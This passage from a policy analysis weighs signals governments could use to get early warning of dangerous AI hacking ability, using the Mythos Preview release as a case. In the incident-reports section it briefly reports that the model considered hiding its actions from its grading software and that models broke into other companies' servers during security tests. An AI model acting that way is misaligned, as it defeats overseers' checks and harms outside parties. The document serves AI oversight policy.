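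In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that the unpublished framework leaves unanswered, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because such a ban would end the early access that American companies give its AISI. That would remove one of the few public sources of independent test results and a useful check on American officials' own tests.

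### Signals from inside a company

Compute is available before training and most test results come near the end. Several other signals can fill the gap.

A developer can test intermediate versions of a model during training. Snell and colleagues' method of fine-tuning weaker models gave useful forecasts at a quarter to half of the compute at which an ability appeared, so tests at a quarter and half of the planned compute could reveal some abilities before they appear. In a four-month run that uses compute at a steady rate, those tests would take place after one and two months. Testing also has to continue through post-training, when Kimi K3.1 Pro gained its exploit skill.

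Internal use gives evidence that no benchmark can, because employees apply a model to their real work, but their reports are prone to exaggeration. According to the system card quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, several people claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, but closer inspection did not support their claims. A government that received such reports would need people who could check them.

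California's law requires the larger companies to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. That is slow compared with recent progress. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it widely. If its due dates fall at random, a quarterly report has only a 46% chance of coming due within a 42-day period.

Incident reports show whether a model takes harmful actions and whether safeguards work, both of which are hard to learn from ability tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. In one training episode, the model considered how to hide its actions from the software that graded it. Rules that cover only released products would miss such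 events.

Legal definitions can also be too narrow to cover near misses. Most of the incidents that California requires companies to report involve death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that breaks into another company's servers during a security test, as several did in the summer of 2026, might not count if nobody got hurt. Requiring companies to report near misses would produce more false alarms but also more warnings.

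### Breaks in a capability index

A combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can show that the pace of progress has changed. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the company's system card. But the slope of a new trend is uncertain until several models lie on it. A single model's distance above the old trend line can be calculated sooner and better measures a one-time jump. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend and Opus 4.7, nine days later, about one point above.

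The result also depends on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on trend in Epoch AI's public index, where growth had already sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined that earlier change and warns that the speed-up may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check. A general index can therefore confirm a lasting change in pace over several models, but it is poor at detecting a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. An index of security tests alone, like Epoch AI's, is better suited to that.

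### What each signal could have shown about Mythos Preview

The table shows roughly when each of these signals could have given a government watching them all from late 2025 useful information about Mythos Preview. The compute figure is Greenblatt's guess, and the row on earlier models assumes that a test like ExploitBench, which came out in May 2026, had existed a few months sooner.

| Signal | Earliest date | What it could have shown | What it would have missed |
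|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Before training began | A run of about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the EU threshold and ten times California's | Any sign of unusual hacking skill |
| Partial-credit tests of earlier models | Before April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained some control inside Chrome's sandbox on 10 of 41 flaws | When a model would get past the sandbox |
| Tests of intermediate versions | During training, before February 24 | Signs of very strong general ability, and exploit skill if anyone tested for it | Gains from later post-training |
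| Internal use | February 24 | How the model performed on real work and whether it acted recklessly | A reliable measure of its skill |
| Incident reports | February or March | Harmful actions by early versions | How capable the model was when it behaved well |
| Government tests before release | Between February 24 and April 7 | Ability to take over a simulated company network | Performance against active defenders |
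| Anthropic's capability index | By April 7 | A score above the company's earlier trend | Whether this was a single jump or a lasting acceleration |

The best evidence of dangerous hacking skill came late, and Anthropic had it first. The company noticed early in training that the model would probably be very capable, but it did not have to tell anyone outside the company. When it announced the model, its latest risk report covered no model stronger than Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave government testers access before the announcement, but the system card's account of the release does not include the number of days they had.

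A compute threshold would have drawn officials' attention to Anthropic months earlier, but also to every other company with a training run that large. It would not have shown them the need to prepare for browser exploits in particular, which the partial-credit tests could have done. If a model often gets partway through an exploit, that is a reason to test its successor on the whole task, even when nobody can predict whether the successor will complete it.

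If AI companies had been required to notify the government when their staff began using a clearly stronger model, the government could have had up to six weeks' warning. Open-source maintainers take about two weeks to fix a serious flaw, so this would have been enough time to repair some of the most important software, provided the government could test the model quickly and knew which maintainers to call.
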